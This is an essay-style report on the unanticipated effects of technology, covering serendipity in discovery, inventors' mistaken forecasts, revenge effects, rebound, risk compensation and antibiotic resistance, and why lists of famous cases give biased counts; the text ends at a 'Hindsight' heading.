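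*Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel Prize, and finds that about one in six involved a reported moment of serendipity. Its main argument is that new tools explain these moments. Once scientists have a better microscope or spectrograph, someone will soon see something unexpected, and others with the same tool could have found it too. One of its examples is the discovery of X-rays with a discharge tube. But physicists had been using such tubes for decades before X-rays were discovered in 1895, so the tool can't explain the timing of the discovery.

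A short review in *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) gives two earlier estimates. Scientists credited serendipity in 8.3% of the accounts they wrote of their own most-cited papers, and a survey of over 3,000 researchers gave a figure of 17%. The review also cites the drug study for a rate of 33%, but the nearest figure in that study is the 35.2% for cancer drugs, most of which are derivatives.

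### Following the money

Another approach is to compare what a funder paid researchers to study with what they produced. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, is well suited to this comparison because it labels each grant with the diseases and research areas the grant covers.

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) paired 90,962 NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2016 with the papers they produced, which gave about 1.25 million pairs. The NIH labels grants but not papers, so the team trained software on the grant summaries and used it to label the papers in the same way. They called a label unexpected if the paper had it and the grant didn't. The paper had at least one unexpected label in 70% of pairs, or 58% after the team merged similar labels, some of which were nearly synonyms. Only 13% of pairs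 had no label in common, or 11% after merging.

If a grant for diabetes research led to a paper on diabetes and kidney disease, the paper would count towards the 70% but not the 13%. It may have surprised nobody, because doctors have long known that diabetes damages the kidneys. Aslan and colleagues accept that their "unexpected" results may not have been unexpected to the investigators. The software seems fairly reliable. Two experts who classified 38 pairs by hand, using a different list of diseases, agreed with it on 18 of the 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected and 15 of the 19 it hadn't.

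The evidence is mixed on whether research aimed at a goal produces fewer surprises, as Bush would have predicted. Papers from disease-focused grants had a slightly smaller share of unexpected labels. But when the NIH had asked for applications on a specific topic, the resulting papers were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected label than papers from other grants.

Patents are closer to technology than papers are. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced NIH funding from 1980 to 2005 through the resulting papers to the drug and biotechnology company patents that built on them. They defined a disease area by the NIH institute that funded the research, and about half of the patents concerned a different area from the one funded. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a label on a paper, since a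 company thought the result worth patenting, but it is no better as evidence of surprise. Institutes have broad remits, and a cancer institute may fund work on cell division knowing that it will matter for other diseases.

### Why the shares differ so much

These estimates range from about 6% to 70%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Requiring that a paper be labeled unexpected is a much weaker condition than requiring a story about an accident. People who study such stories also disagree about how much luck serendipity requires. In the research magazine Horizons, the historian Lorraine Daston defines it broadly, to include a researcher whose mind is "sharpened to see every little hint". The philosopher Telmo Pievani considers that the least accidental form of serendipity and is more interested in discoveries that depended mostly on chance.

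The classification of a discovery can also depend on who describes it. In 1961 Osamu Shimomura was studying how a jellyfish glows. Jayaraj (2025), in *Nobel Prizes*, describes a day of failed experiments that ended when he threw a sample into the sink and saw a blue flash. In that account he solved a definite problem by accident, which would make the discovery Mertonian. Pievani, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Expect the unexpected* (2024), says he was cataloguing the animal's proteins "out of pure curiosity", with no hint that biologists would later use one of them to mark cells. That account would make the discovery Stephanian.

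Scientific papers are not much help in settling such questions, because scientists leave out the dead ends and present their work as a logical argument. The biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper was a fraud. The physicist Richard Feynman used his Nobel lecture to describe how his ideas had really developed, because he thought no journal would print such an account. Some scientists also fear that admitting to luck will make them look less competent. The resulting omissions lower the counts of unplanned discoveries. Grant applications can raise them, Yaqub points out, because applicants write what they think will win the money, which may not be what they expect to find. A result the scientist already had in mind can then look like a surprise to anyone comparing it with the application.

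The counts also depend on how much of a discovery's history coders include. Penicillin is counted as serendipitous because of one contaminated dish. If coders classified each year of work instead of each discovery, nearly all of penicillin's history would count as planned.

### Surprises that nobody pursued

Despite these problems, the studies all find that research regularly produces unplanned benefits. Anyone who restricts a field should expect to lose some benefits that nobody could have predicted. The studies are much weaker evidence that a technology will bring mostly good surprises once it is in use, because researchers choose which surprises to pursue.

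Suppose a laboratory gets 100 unexpected results in a year (the numbers are invented). Ninety-six come from dirty glassware or faulty equipment, three are new compounds that turn out to be poisonous, and one becomes a useful drug. Three of the four real surprises, or 75%, are harmful. But the chemists easily set the poisons aside, and only the drug gets into a book about happy accidents, so the harmful share in the book is zero. Ross and colleagues call this a "publication bias", since people tell these stories only when they end well.

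Good surprises get lost as well. A student named Scott reported in his master's dissertation that a secretion from the pancreas controls how the body uses sugar. His supervisor dismissed the idea and edited Scott's article before publication, then wrote to apologise years later. Laboratories therefore produce more good surprises than the record contains, but we cannot tell whether they lose as many good ones as bad ones.

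Some discoveries on the list also did harm. The 84 drugs counted as lucky discoveries include thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol, both of which injured children whose mothers had taken them during pregnancy. They are on the list because each also has a medical use. X-rays gave many early operators burns and cancers, which none of the counts of serendipity would include.

Once a product is on sale, its buyers do some of the same filtering. They keep unexpected uses they like and stop using products that cause them immediate injury. But they can't reject a product over a harm they don't notice, and they have less reason to reject it over a harm to other people. A family that bought a refrigerator in 1950 could not detect chlorine in the stratosphere, and the lead from a driver's exhaust mostly reached other people's children.

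## What inventors got wrong about the uses of their inventions

Buyers often settle on a use for a product that its inventor did not expect. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why in a 1996 conference paper, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. He thought that once a new device works and is on sale, new uncertainties begin about what people will do with it and how much it will matter. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had encouraged people to assume that the big uncertainties were over by then. Rosenberg suggested that "ignorance" might be a better word than "uncertainty", because decision-makers often lack even a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

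### Why uses are hard to foresee

One of Rosenberg's reasons is that new devices usually start out primitive. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long and was bound to be unreliable. People who saw little demand for computers in the late 1940s may have been right about machines like ENIAC, but they didn't expect engineers to make computers so much smaller, cheaper and faster. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines were impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

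A device may also need a second invention before it is much use. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled in 1968 that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, had at first refused to patent it because light waves had never been of any importance to communications. That was true until there were glass fibres good enough to carry telephone calls. The fibres of the early 1960s were not, and a well-regarded book on the telecommunications industry still left fibres out in 1981. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000. Surgeons, printers and record companies found other uses for lasers. These unexpected uses were overwhelmingly good, though armies use lasers too. The lawyers' mistake probably did Bell little harm, since the company eventually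 patented the laser.

People also tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, people thought of railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was too rough for a canal. Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvement in Telegraphy."

Radio is the clearest example of this habit. Guglielmo Marconi expected to sell it to steamship companies, navies and newspapers, which needed to send private messages to places that wires couldn't reach. As late as 1915, J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said that the wireless telephone would "act mainly as an extension of the wire system". Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which was presumably a defect for customers like Marconi's, but broadcasters built an industry on it. David Sarnoff, who had much less technical education than Marconi, imagined radio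 bringing music and news into every household, and after the First World War he led the company RCA in that direction.

Broadcasting was an unexpected use of radio that did both good and harm. It brought entertainment and news to people who had little of either, and in the 1930s it let dictators talk to a whole country at once. Marconi's forecast that radio would carry private messages looks better today than it did then, because mobile phones use radio for this purpose.

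Another of Rosenberg's reasons is that engineers often build something to solve one narrow problem. The makers of the first steam engines wanted to pump water out of mines and had no reason to think about cotton mills or ships. His last reason is that technical skill doesn't help much with guessing what people want. Howard Aiken, a pioneer of computing at Harvard, said in 1956 that it would be "the most amazing coincidence" if a machine designed to solve differential equations were also suited to preparing a department store's bills.

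### Edison and the phonograph

Thomas Edison predicted how the phonograph would be used in *The Phonograph and its Future* (North American Review, 1878), published within months of his building the first one. He wrote that its "main utility" would be dictating letters. A businessman would speak into the machine, post the sheet of foil and save the cost of a clerk. Edison was designing the standard model for that purpose. He also predicted recorded books for the blind, elocution lessons, talking clocks and recordings of dying relatives. He promised talking dolls for that Christmas, but his company did not sell any until 1890.

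The dictation business went badly at first. Early office phonographs did not work well and had no significant effect on office work, according to the Early Office Museum's *Antique Dictating Machines*. Historical Voices' *Introduction to Early Voices* credits local sales companies with discovering that the public would pay for entertainment. In 1892 The Phonogram, the trade journal of the American phonograph companies, carried advertisements for records of bands, banjos and singers alongside an article on dictation.

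Historical Voices also states that the major manufacturers had not anticipated public entertainment, which is wrong about Edison. He wrote in 1878 that people would "undoubtedly" devote the phonograph to music, and he looked forward to hearing the soprano Adelina Patti on it. His mistake was to rank music below dictation and design the machine for dictation. Whether that counts as a failure of foresight depends on how strictly we judge. Edison himself announced in *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), shortly before launching an improved model, that his predictions "are now verified".

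The growth of recorded music was a good surprise, at least in its size. But Edison was too hopeful about some other uses. He thought that people would routinely record their telephone calls, and that two men with important business might prefer to move half a mile apart and negotiate by telephone to have a record. He also listed, apparently as an achievement, that the phonograph could already capture sound "with or without the knowledge or consent" of its source. Secret recording later became a threat to privacy, and it was a foreseeable one.

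### Weapons that were supposed to save lives

Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked machine gun in November 1862. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes an 1877 letter in which he explained why. In 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis and come back wounded, sick or dead, and most of the dead had died of disease. He reasoned that if one man with a gun could do "as much battle duty as a hundred", countries would not need large armies, and fewer men would face battle or disease.

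Gatling's argument works only if a government that can replace a hundred men with one sends only one. Instead, governments and their enemies kept the hundred men and bought the guns too. In 1879 a single Gatling killed 473 Zulus within minutes, according to American Heritage. By the First World War, armies were far larger than in Gatling's day, and they had replaced his gun with the fully automatic Maxim. American Heritage repeats a claim that machine guns caused 92% of the casualties in that war. That can't be right, since historians generally attribute most of them to artillery, but the unanticipated effects were still plainly harmful.

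It is less clear that Gatling was surprised. He wrote the letter about fifteen years after the patent, and he had been selling the gun for most of that time. The American Society of Arms Collectors' *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (1991) gives a less lofty origin, in which a friend, the future president Benjamin Harrison, encouraged him to turn his talent to weapons. The copy of the letter in Civil War Guns' *The Gatling Gun* (2018) is dated 15 June. Ten weeks later, after railway strikes in which more than a hundred people had died, his company offered Gatlings to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad. The company's treasurer wrote that one gun could "clear a street or track, and keep it clear" (transcribed on the blog Harry's Place, 2013). This doesn't prove that Gatling was lying about 1861, but like Merton's fallen horseman, he described his intentions only after he knew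 the result.

People often tell a similar story about Alfred Nobel and dynamite, but with less reason. Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, notes that Alfred worked in his father's laboratory in St Petersburg and that the family invented naval mines for Russia, but that he developed dynamite for civilian work, such as the Gotthard railway tunnel. Its main benefits were therefore expected. Its use by political groups, which began setting off dynamite bombs in the 1880s, may have been an unwelcome surprise. Nobel's important military explosive was ballistite, a nearly smokeless powder that he sought to patent in 1887.

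Five years after that, Nobel reportedly told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because civilised nations would recoil and disband their troops once two army corps could destroy each other in a second. The First World War did not test this prediction, since no weapon of 1914 could do what he described. Nuclear weapons can, and the countries that own them have so far avoided all-out war with one another, though none has disbanded its army. Nobel may have been partly right about deterrence, but it is too early to say, because a single nuclear war would prove him wrong.

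### Quotations that nobody can trace

In repeating Nobel's remark, writers have turned it from reported speech into a letter, given it an earlier date and connected it with a more famous invention, dynamite. Peter Nobel describes a conversation in Zurich in 1892 in which Alfred "is said" to have made the remark. Evan Andrews, writing for History.com, quotes it from a letter of 1890. The Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize* places it in a letter without a date, and National Geographic (2017) treats it as evidence of what Nobel believed about dynamite.

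Edison's predictions have been misreported in a milder way. History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* reproduces a numbered list of uses, supposedly from his 1878 article, with dictation first and music fourth. Most of the ideas are in the article, but the list and its wording are not, and the numbers make his ranking look more precise than it was.

The most famous bad forecast in computing was probably never made. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. His biographer Kevin Maney looked for the remark and found no speech or document that contained it. The most likely source is a story about unexpectedly strong demand that Watson's son told shareholders in 1953. IBM had taken the plans for one new model to about twenty organisations, expecting five orders, and received eighteen.

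Watson did misjudge the market for computers, although the "five computers" quote is fake. Rosenberg, relying on the historian Paul Ceruzzi, reports that Watson rejected the idea of a large market and that most people before 1950 thought a few computers would satisfy the world. The fake quote is more entertaining, so writers who need an opening anecdote can copy it from one another, and few readers will check a line that fits what they already believe about experts. Scholars also repeat poorly sourced quotes. In a comment printed with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes to Lord Kelvin the prediction that people had already invented most of what they could. Others attribute it to Charles Duell, who ran the US patent office in 1899, and there is no good evidence for either attribution. Rosenberg also quotes a future leader of the radio industry who could think of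 no regular use for broadcasting except Sunday sermons, but he gives neither the man's name nor the date of the remark, so it is safer not to use it as evidence.

Aiken's comment and Carty's are better evidence, because each has a named speaker and a year. The doubtful quotations do some harm even when they exaggerate a real mistake, because nearly all of them are used to mock people who expected too little from technology. A reader who learns history from them will think that experts err mainly in that direction.

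### Are experts missing the benefits now?

It is largely true that experts missed the benefits of the computer and the laser. People who are optimistic about a new technology often conclude that today's experts must be missing benefits too, but that doesn't follow, mainly because Rosenberg picked technologies that had become very important. He called his own evidence "anecdotal". The economist Luc Soete, who also commented on the paper, wondered whether historians take an interest in certain technologies because their effects were so unexpected.

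Suppose inventors launch 100 products and expect a million customers for each. Ninety products get no customers, and the other ten get ten million each. The inventors' average forecast was exactly right. But a historian who writes only about the ten successes will find that every forecast was ten times too low, and could easily conclude that inventors lack imagination.

Rosenberg says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, and he mentions Concorde, which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers several billion dollars. According to Mokyr, 70% of new supermarket products are gone within a year. He adds that mid-century forecasters expected space travel to be common by the 1990s, while others feared that governments would have total control over their citizens or that machines would leave people without work. None of this had happened by 1996.

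Rosenberg's explanations, too, apply to harms as much as to benefits. Nobody could tell from the hand-cranked Gatling gun how deadly the Maxim gun would be, or from ENIAC how useful a laptop would be. Some uses also depend on a second invention, and its absence can delay a harm as easily as a benefit.

Doubting that a technology will be useful is also different from warning that it is dangerous. Bell's lawyers and Aiken doubted usefulness. William Clark, who warned about lead dust in 1922, did not dispute that leaded petrol would sell. We can learn very little from the doubters' mistakes about how often people like Clark are wrong. To find out which way forecasts are biased, someone would have to collect predictions made in advance, including predictions about technologies that failed, and score them all.

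Rosenberg's cases support low confidence in any detailed forecast of use, whether hopeful or gloomy, but Gatling's example does not prove that inventors always overlook harm. Rosenberg concluded that governments should back several technologies at once and commit to them in stages, instead of choosing one early, as he thought the United States had done with nuclear power. He was concerned about wasted money, and his advice works best where a government can still change its decision after seeing how people use a technology.

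## Technologies that produced the opposite of their purpose

If Richard Gatling really meant his gun to save lives, it did the opposite. The historian Edward Tenner collected milder cases, from burglar alarms to pesticides, in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996) and called them revenge effects. These effects work against the purpose for which people adopted a technology. Tenner told The Daily Princetonian that the book is about "how technology often cancels our reasons for using it" (*Unexpected effects of new technology*, 2001). The book contains few measurements of how much of a technology's benefit these effects cancel.

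### What counts as a revenge effect

Tenner calls it a side effect when chemotherapy makes a patient bald, and a revenge effect when it causes a second cancer as lethal as the first. Merrill (1999) quotes this example in a review of Tenner's book, also titled *Why Things Bite Back*.

Trade-offs are also different, because the harm is to something other than what the technology was meant to improve. Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge* reproduces Tenner's example of the difference. If safety equipment raises air fares, that is a trade-off. But if a rule made parents buy a separate seat for each infant, some families would drive instead of flying, and more children might die on the road than the seats saved in the air. In 2003, Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States, and that the rule would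 cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving.

Tenner sorts revenge effects into five types.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging | The problem moves somewhere else | Air conditioning cools a building and heats the street |
| Repeating | People do a task more often instead of saving time | Better household appliances led to higher standards of cleanliness, so housework took as long as before |
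| Recomplicating | A simpler device acquires new complications | Touch-tone telephones were quick to dial until longer codes and voice menus arrived |
| Regenerating | The remedy multiplies the problem | A pesticide kills the pest's natural enemies |
| Recongesting | New space fills up | Traffic clogs a new ring road |

The types describe outcomes without explaining them. A review in the London Review of Books objected that Tenner had found no general mechanism, and that the line between a revenge effect and a side effect depends on how we describe the technology's purpose. For example, Tenner says better equipment and sports medicine have made sport duller, but this is a revenge effect only if they were meant to make sport more exciting.

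Tenner also argues that technology tends to replace acute problems with chronic ones. In the late 1970s, faster evacuation and a federal programme sharply reduced the number of Americans who died of head injuries before reaching hospital, and many more people with severe brain damage now need daily care. But most of those patients would otherwise be dead, so it is odd to count their survival as a harm of faster evacuation. Tenner also suggests that better forecasts and building codes encourage people to live in places prone to natural disasters. In *Doing Better, Feeling Worse*, the physicist James Trefil points out that Tenner's own figures show far more deaths in poorer countries, which have less of this protection.

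Tenner also describes the opposite case, which he calls a reverse revenge effect, where a setback or danger brings an unexpected gain. His talk *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of penicillin, which drug companies had separately tried and failed to make in large quantities. During the Second World War, an American government agency brought them together, and within two years they went from one-litre flasks to 10,000-gallon vats.

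Eugene Rosa, a professor of environmental policy, thought the name revealed the bias. He argued in a letter to Invention & Technology (*When Readers Bite Back*, 1997) that people are equally bad at predicting good and bad surprises, and that Tenner had treated the good ones as an awkward exception. Tenner agreed that he had emphasised the negative, partly to keep the book short. Like the histories of serendipity, his collection therefore can't show what share of surprises are harmful.

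### Rebound

An efficient boiler makes warmth cheaper, so people may heat their homes more. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving that disappears in this way. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) gives the standard formula, which amounts to:

Rebound (%) = (1 − actual reduction in energy use ÷ expected reduction) × 100

Suppose a family uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year and buys a boiler that should save 2,000, but then turns up the thermostat and saves only 1,400. The family has lost 600 of the expected 2,000, a rebound of 30%. If its gas use rose to 10,500 instead, it would lose the full 2,000 and use 500 more than before, a rebound of 125%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, and only backfire would be a full reversal of the boiler's purpose.

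Estimates of the rebound effect depend on how much of the economy researchers include. *The rebound effect in road transport*, which pools 76 studies, puts the direct effect, mostly extra driving, at about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. Drivers may also spend their fuel savings on other things that use energy, such as flights. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,118 estimates from 43 studies of households and finds an average total effect of 41% to 52%.

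Estimates for industry are much less settled. DESNZ's *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a review commissioned by the British energy department, found only 17 relevant studies, and their results depended mainly on the method. One family of economic models gave rebounds of 1% to 25%, another gave 18% to 134%, and statistical analyses, typically of data from individual firms, gave 20% to more than 200%. These results don't rule out backfire in some industries, and they give little idea of how common it is.

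The long-running dispute is over how efficiency gains affect energy use across whole economies. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they would make steam power worth using in more places. According to Stern (2020), theory still does little to narrow the range of possible answers. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, found little support for backfire, in which efficiency gains increase total energy use, though they thought much remained unknown about rebound through innovation and productivity. But Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated in 2021 that rebound in the United States reaches roughly 100% within a few years, which would mean that efficiency gains save almost no energy.

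Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson calculated that lighting in Britain became about 1,000 times as efficient between 1800 and 2000, while each person's use of light grew about 6,500-fold. Energy use for lighting therefore rose more than sixfold per person. But incomes rose about fifteenfold over the same period, and richer people would have bought more light anyway. This is another case of Merton's problem of causal imputation, because it is hard to tell from the historical record how much of the increase came from efficiency and how much from income.

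Rebound is also a doubtful example of an unanticipated effect. Jevons described it a century and a half ago, and British guidance on appraising policies now discusses it, so officials who subsidise boilers are accepting a known effect. It also has a benefit, since the family with the new boiler has a warmer house.

### Risk compensation

People may take more risks when they are protected. Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking hard. In an interview with Invention & Technology, published as *Why Things Bite Back*, Tenner said his book grew partly from the observation that early buyers of cars with these brakes tended to be risk-takers, who used the brakes to drive faster. But if the buyers were already reckless, a high accident rate among them would not show what effect the brakes had.

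A Munich taxi company provided a better test in the 1980s. Some of its taxis had anti-lock brakes but were otherwise identical to the rest, and most drivers were randomly assigned to one kind or the other. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, who published the results in 1994, found that the accident rate was slightly higher with anti-lock brakes, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Observers posing as passengers noticed that drivers with the new brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. This riskier driving seems to have cancelled the brakes' entire safety benefit.

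The American evidence is more favourable. Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang of the US road safety agency reported in 2009 that anti-lock brakes reduced car crashes overall by 6% but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fewer cars hit pedestrians or skidded into other vehicles on wet roads, but more ran off the road, which may be due to panicked steering rather than recklessness. When a driver swerves with locked wheels, the car slides straight on, whereas a car with anti-lock brakes still responds to the steering and can end up in a ditch.

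Risk compensation is much harder to find with seat belts. The encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* mentions that belts may sometimes increase hazards, but gives no data. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules saved no lives overall, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and road deaths across American states. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and saw no significant evidence that belted drivers were more careless.

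Bicycle helmets do not appear to encourage risky riding. Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of the question in 2019. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

These results are evidence against the strongest version of the theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to its old level. Tenner doesn't endorse it either, according to the London Review of Books. The difference may arise because a driver can feel better brakes on every trip, while a belt doesn't change how the car handles.

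### Resistance

Bacteria and insects adapt by natural selection. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, and any that survive have less competition and multiply. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant microbes, so resistance was foreseen, if not its scale.

The best current estimate of that scale, published by an international consortium in *The Lancet* in 2024, is that bacterial resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. This figure counts people who would have lived if the same infection had responded to drugs. A larger figure also in circulation, 4.71 million, counts everyone who died of a resistant infection, including those whom a working drug would not have saved. The consortium projected 39 million deaths caused by resistance between 2025 and 2050.

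Nobody has an equally good worldwide figure for the lives antibiotics save. In a 2019 review, Matthew Hutchings and colleagues credit them with extending the average lifespan by 23 years, but American life expectancy rose by only about 16 years between 1940 and 2019, partly because of vaccines and heart treatments. Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith (2010) made a more careful estimate for the sulfa drugs, which reached American patients a few years before penicillin. They estimated that between 1937 and 1943 these drugs cut pneumonia deaths by 17% to 32% and maternal deaths by 24% to 36%, and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. Later antibiotics were more effective and treated more diseases.

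The 1.14 million deaths are mostly a lost benefit of antibiotics, because the figure compares resistant infections with ones that a drug could cure. If antibiotics had never existed, most of these patients would have died anyway, along with many others whom the drugs still save. Resistance could in theory make a drug worse than useless, for instance if resistant strains were also more dangerous, but it usually leaves patients as they were before the drug existed.

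Antibiotics have a true revenge effect on some patients. They kill harmless gut bacteria, making room for *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. The US Centers for Disease Control estimated that the infection killed 12,800 Americans in 2017, many of whom had been taking antibiotics for something else.

### Full reversals

In these three fields, unintended effects often cancel part of a technology's benefit, but much more rarely make the problem it was meant to solve worse. This pattern is clearest for seat belts and antibiotics. It is weakest for energy efficiency across a whole economy, where credible estimates suggest that increased energy use cancels nearly all the savings.

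Reversals are easier to find in a particular group than in the total. After the *Titanic* sank, many people concluded that ships needed more lifeboats. In 1915 the *Eastland*, an already unstable ship that its extra boats had made worse, capsized in Chicago, killing 841 people by Tenner's count. Yet lifeboats in general still save lives. Similarly, *Things Do Indeed Bite Back*, a set of notes on Tenner's book, cites passenger air bags that killed small children in minor collisions and concludes that air bags did more harm than they prevented. That may be true of small children in minor collisions, but American regulators attributed about 290 deaths in low-speed crashes to air bags between 1990 and 2008, and credit frontal air bags with saving some 50,000 people by 2017.

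Insecticides on Asian rice are a better example of a technology whose overall effect was the opposite of its purpose. The brown planthopper was a minor pest until farmers sprayed heavily, which killed the spiders that ate it. Peter Kenmore and colleagues showed in Philippine fields in the early 1980s that planthoppers became far more numerous where farmers sprayed. Indonesia banned 57 insecticides for use on rice in 1986, and its harvests kept growing. By contrast, the cane toads brought to Australia to eat beetles failed without making the beetle problem worse, since they had little effect on the beetles.

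For some other supposed reversals, we lack the data to know whether they happened. Merrill repeats Tenner's figures for Philadelphia, where only 3,000 of 157,000 automatic burglar alarm calls over three years were real. The false ones took up the equivalent of 58 full-time police officers, and Tenner suggests that crime may have risen elsewhere as a result. That is possible, but these figures don't measure crime. A few stories are false, such as the claim that scientists bred the lovebug, a nuisance to drivers on the Gulf Coast, to control mosquitoes.

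Nobody has drawn a random sample of technologies and counted the reversals, so "much rarer" is a judgement about the best-studied cases. Researchers study rebound and risk compensation because they suspect an offset, which should make offsets look more common than they are. But companies drop products that obviously defeat their own purpose, often before anyone studies them.

### Is "it will backfire" just a stock argument?

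Albert Hirschman thought people claimed reversals far too readily. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he examined two centuries of attacks on the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. Opponents repeatedly argued that reform would produce the opposite of its aim, which Hirschman called the perversity thesis. This argument is convenient because opponents can claim to share the reformers' goal. A milder argument, the futility thesis, holds that the reform will change nothing. On the rebound scale, futility corresponds to 100% and perversity to anything higher.

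Tenner mostly avoided social policy. He wrote in his reply to Rosa that a book on the subject would have left him "refereeing dozens of debates", with conservatives saying that welfare perpetuates poverty and their opponents saying that free markets lead to monopoly.

Hirschman didn't deny that perverse effects occur, and researchers can sometimes measure them, as they did with the planthoppers. The argument is popular, and people will use it whether or not it is true, which is a reason to ask for such a measurement. Peltzman claimed that car safety rules were futile, and many reformers disliked the claim, but he stated it in numbers of deaths. Cohen and Einav could therefore test the reasoning behind it against belt use in each state, and they found that the reasoning did not hold.

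## Why lists of famous cases give a biased count

Leaded petrol, penicillin and the Gatling gun appear on so many lists partly because they make good stories. To calculate from such a list what share of unanticipated effects were harmful, we would need to know how likely harms and benefits each were to be included. Those likelihoods probably differ, but it isn't obvious which is higher.

### Why lists may contain too many harms

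People pay more attention to bad news. In 2019 Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir showed news videos to more than 1,100 people in 17 countries and measured their heartbeat and sweating. On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative stories, though individuals varied widely. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed tests in which the website Upworthy had given the same story several different headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the number of clicks by 2.3%. An editor who wants readers therefore has a reason to prefer a story about a chemical scandal to one about a chemical that proved unexpectedly useful. Neither study was about technology, so they are evidence for the direction of the bias but not its size.

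Harms are also better documented than benefits because victims can sue, and lawsuits uncover evidence. Lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which historians still use. People rarely sue over an unexpected benefit, so lawyers have little reason to collect evidence of one.

A benefit can also become so familiar that people stop noticing it. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that when they asked people to pick out blue dots and then made blue dots rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. They found the same effect with threatening faces. Something similar may happen when a technology removes a danger. Parents who have never seen diphtheria, for example, may worry more about a sore arm from the vaccine. But judging the color of dots is very different from judging a vaccine, and some evidence points the other way. In studies of personal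 memories, unpleasant feelings usually fade faster than pleasant ones.

### Why lists may contain too few harms

Companies sometimes hide harms or pay people to dispute them. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes how makers of tobacco, lead, asbestos and other products exaggerated scientific uncertainty, a practice often called manufacturing doubt. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured its effect on reviews of research about passive smoking. Of 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. Someone who counted all the reviews would have found that more than a third reached that conclusion, and might have left passive smoking off a list of harms.

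Governments don't always look hard for harms either. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Union spent €28.5 billion on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology research over two decades, and only about 3% of that went to studying possible hazards. The right percentage is hard to say, since people developing a product also discover some of its faults.

Some harms are hard to detect even when people look. The Agency describes three products that regulators restricted promptly once doctors or victims had noticed between four and seven cases of harm from each: the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and a pesticide called DBCP. By then, people had been using all three for decades. The cases stood out because diethylstilbestrol and vinyl chloride caused very rare cancers, and the men affected by DBCP had low sperm counts.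 A product that made heart attacks 1% more common would kill far more people, but no single patient would seem unusual to a doctor.

Abandoned technologies leave few records. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, on about a hundred people who had had heart attacks. Nine of those who took it died, compared with one of those who took a placebo. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the researchers did not publish the result until 1993. By then doctors had given similar drugs to a great many patients, and a large trial had found that some of them were deadly. Abandoned products can take undiscovered benefits with them too, but a product that hurts its users is more likely to be abandoned. (In the extreme case, a technology that killed everyone would leave nobody to list it.)

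Historians have also tended to write about successful technologies. In 1985 John Staudenmaier surveyed two decades of articles in *Technology and Culture*, the field's main journal, and found that few dealt with failed ones. Successful firms keep archives and commission their own histories, but the businesses they ruined can't.

### Hindsight

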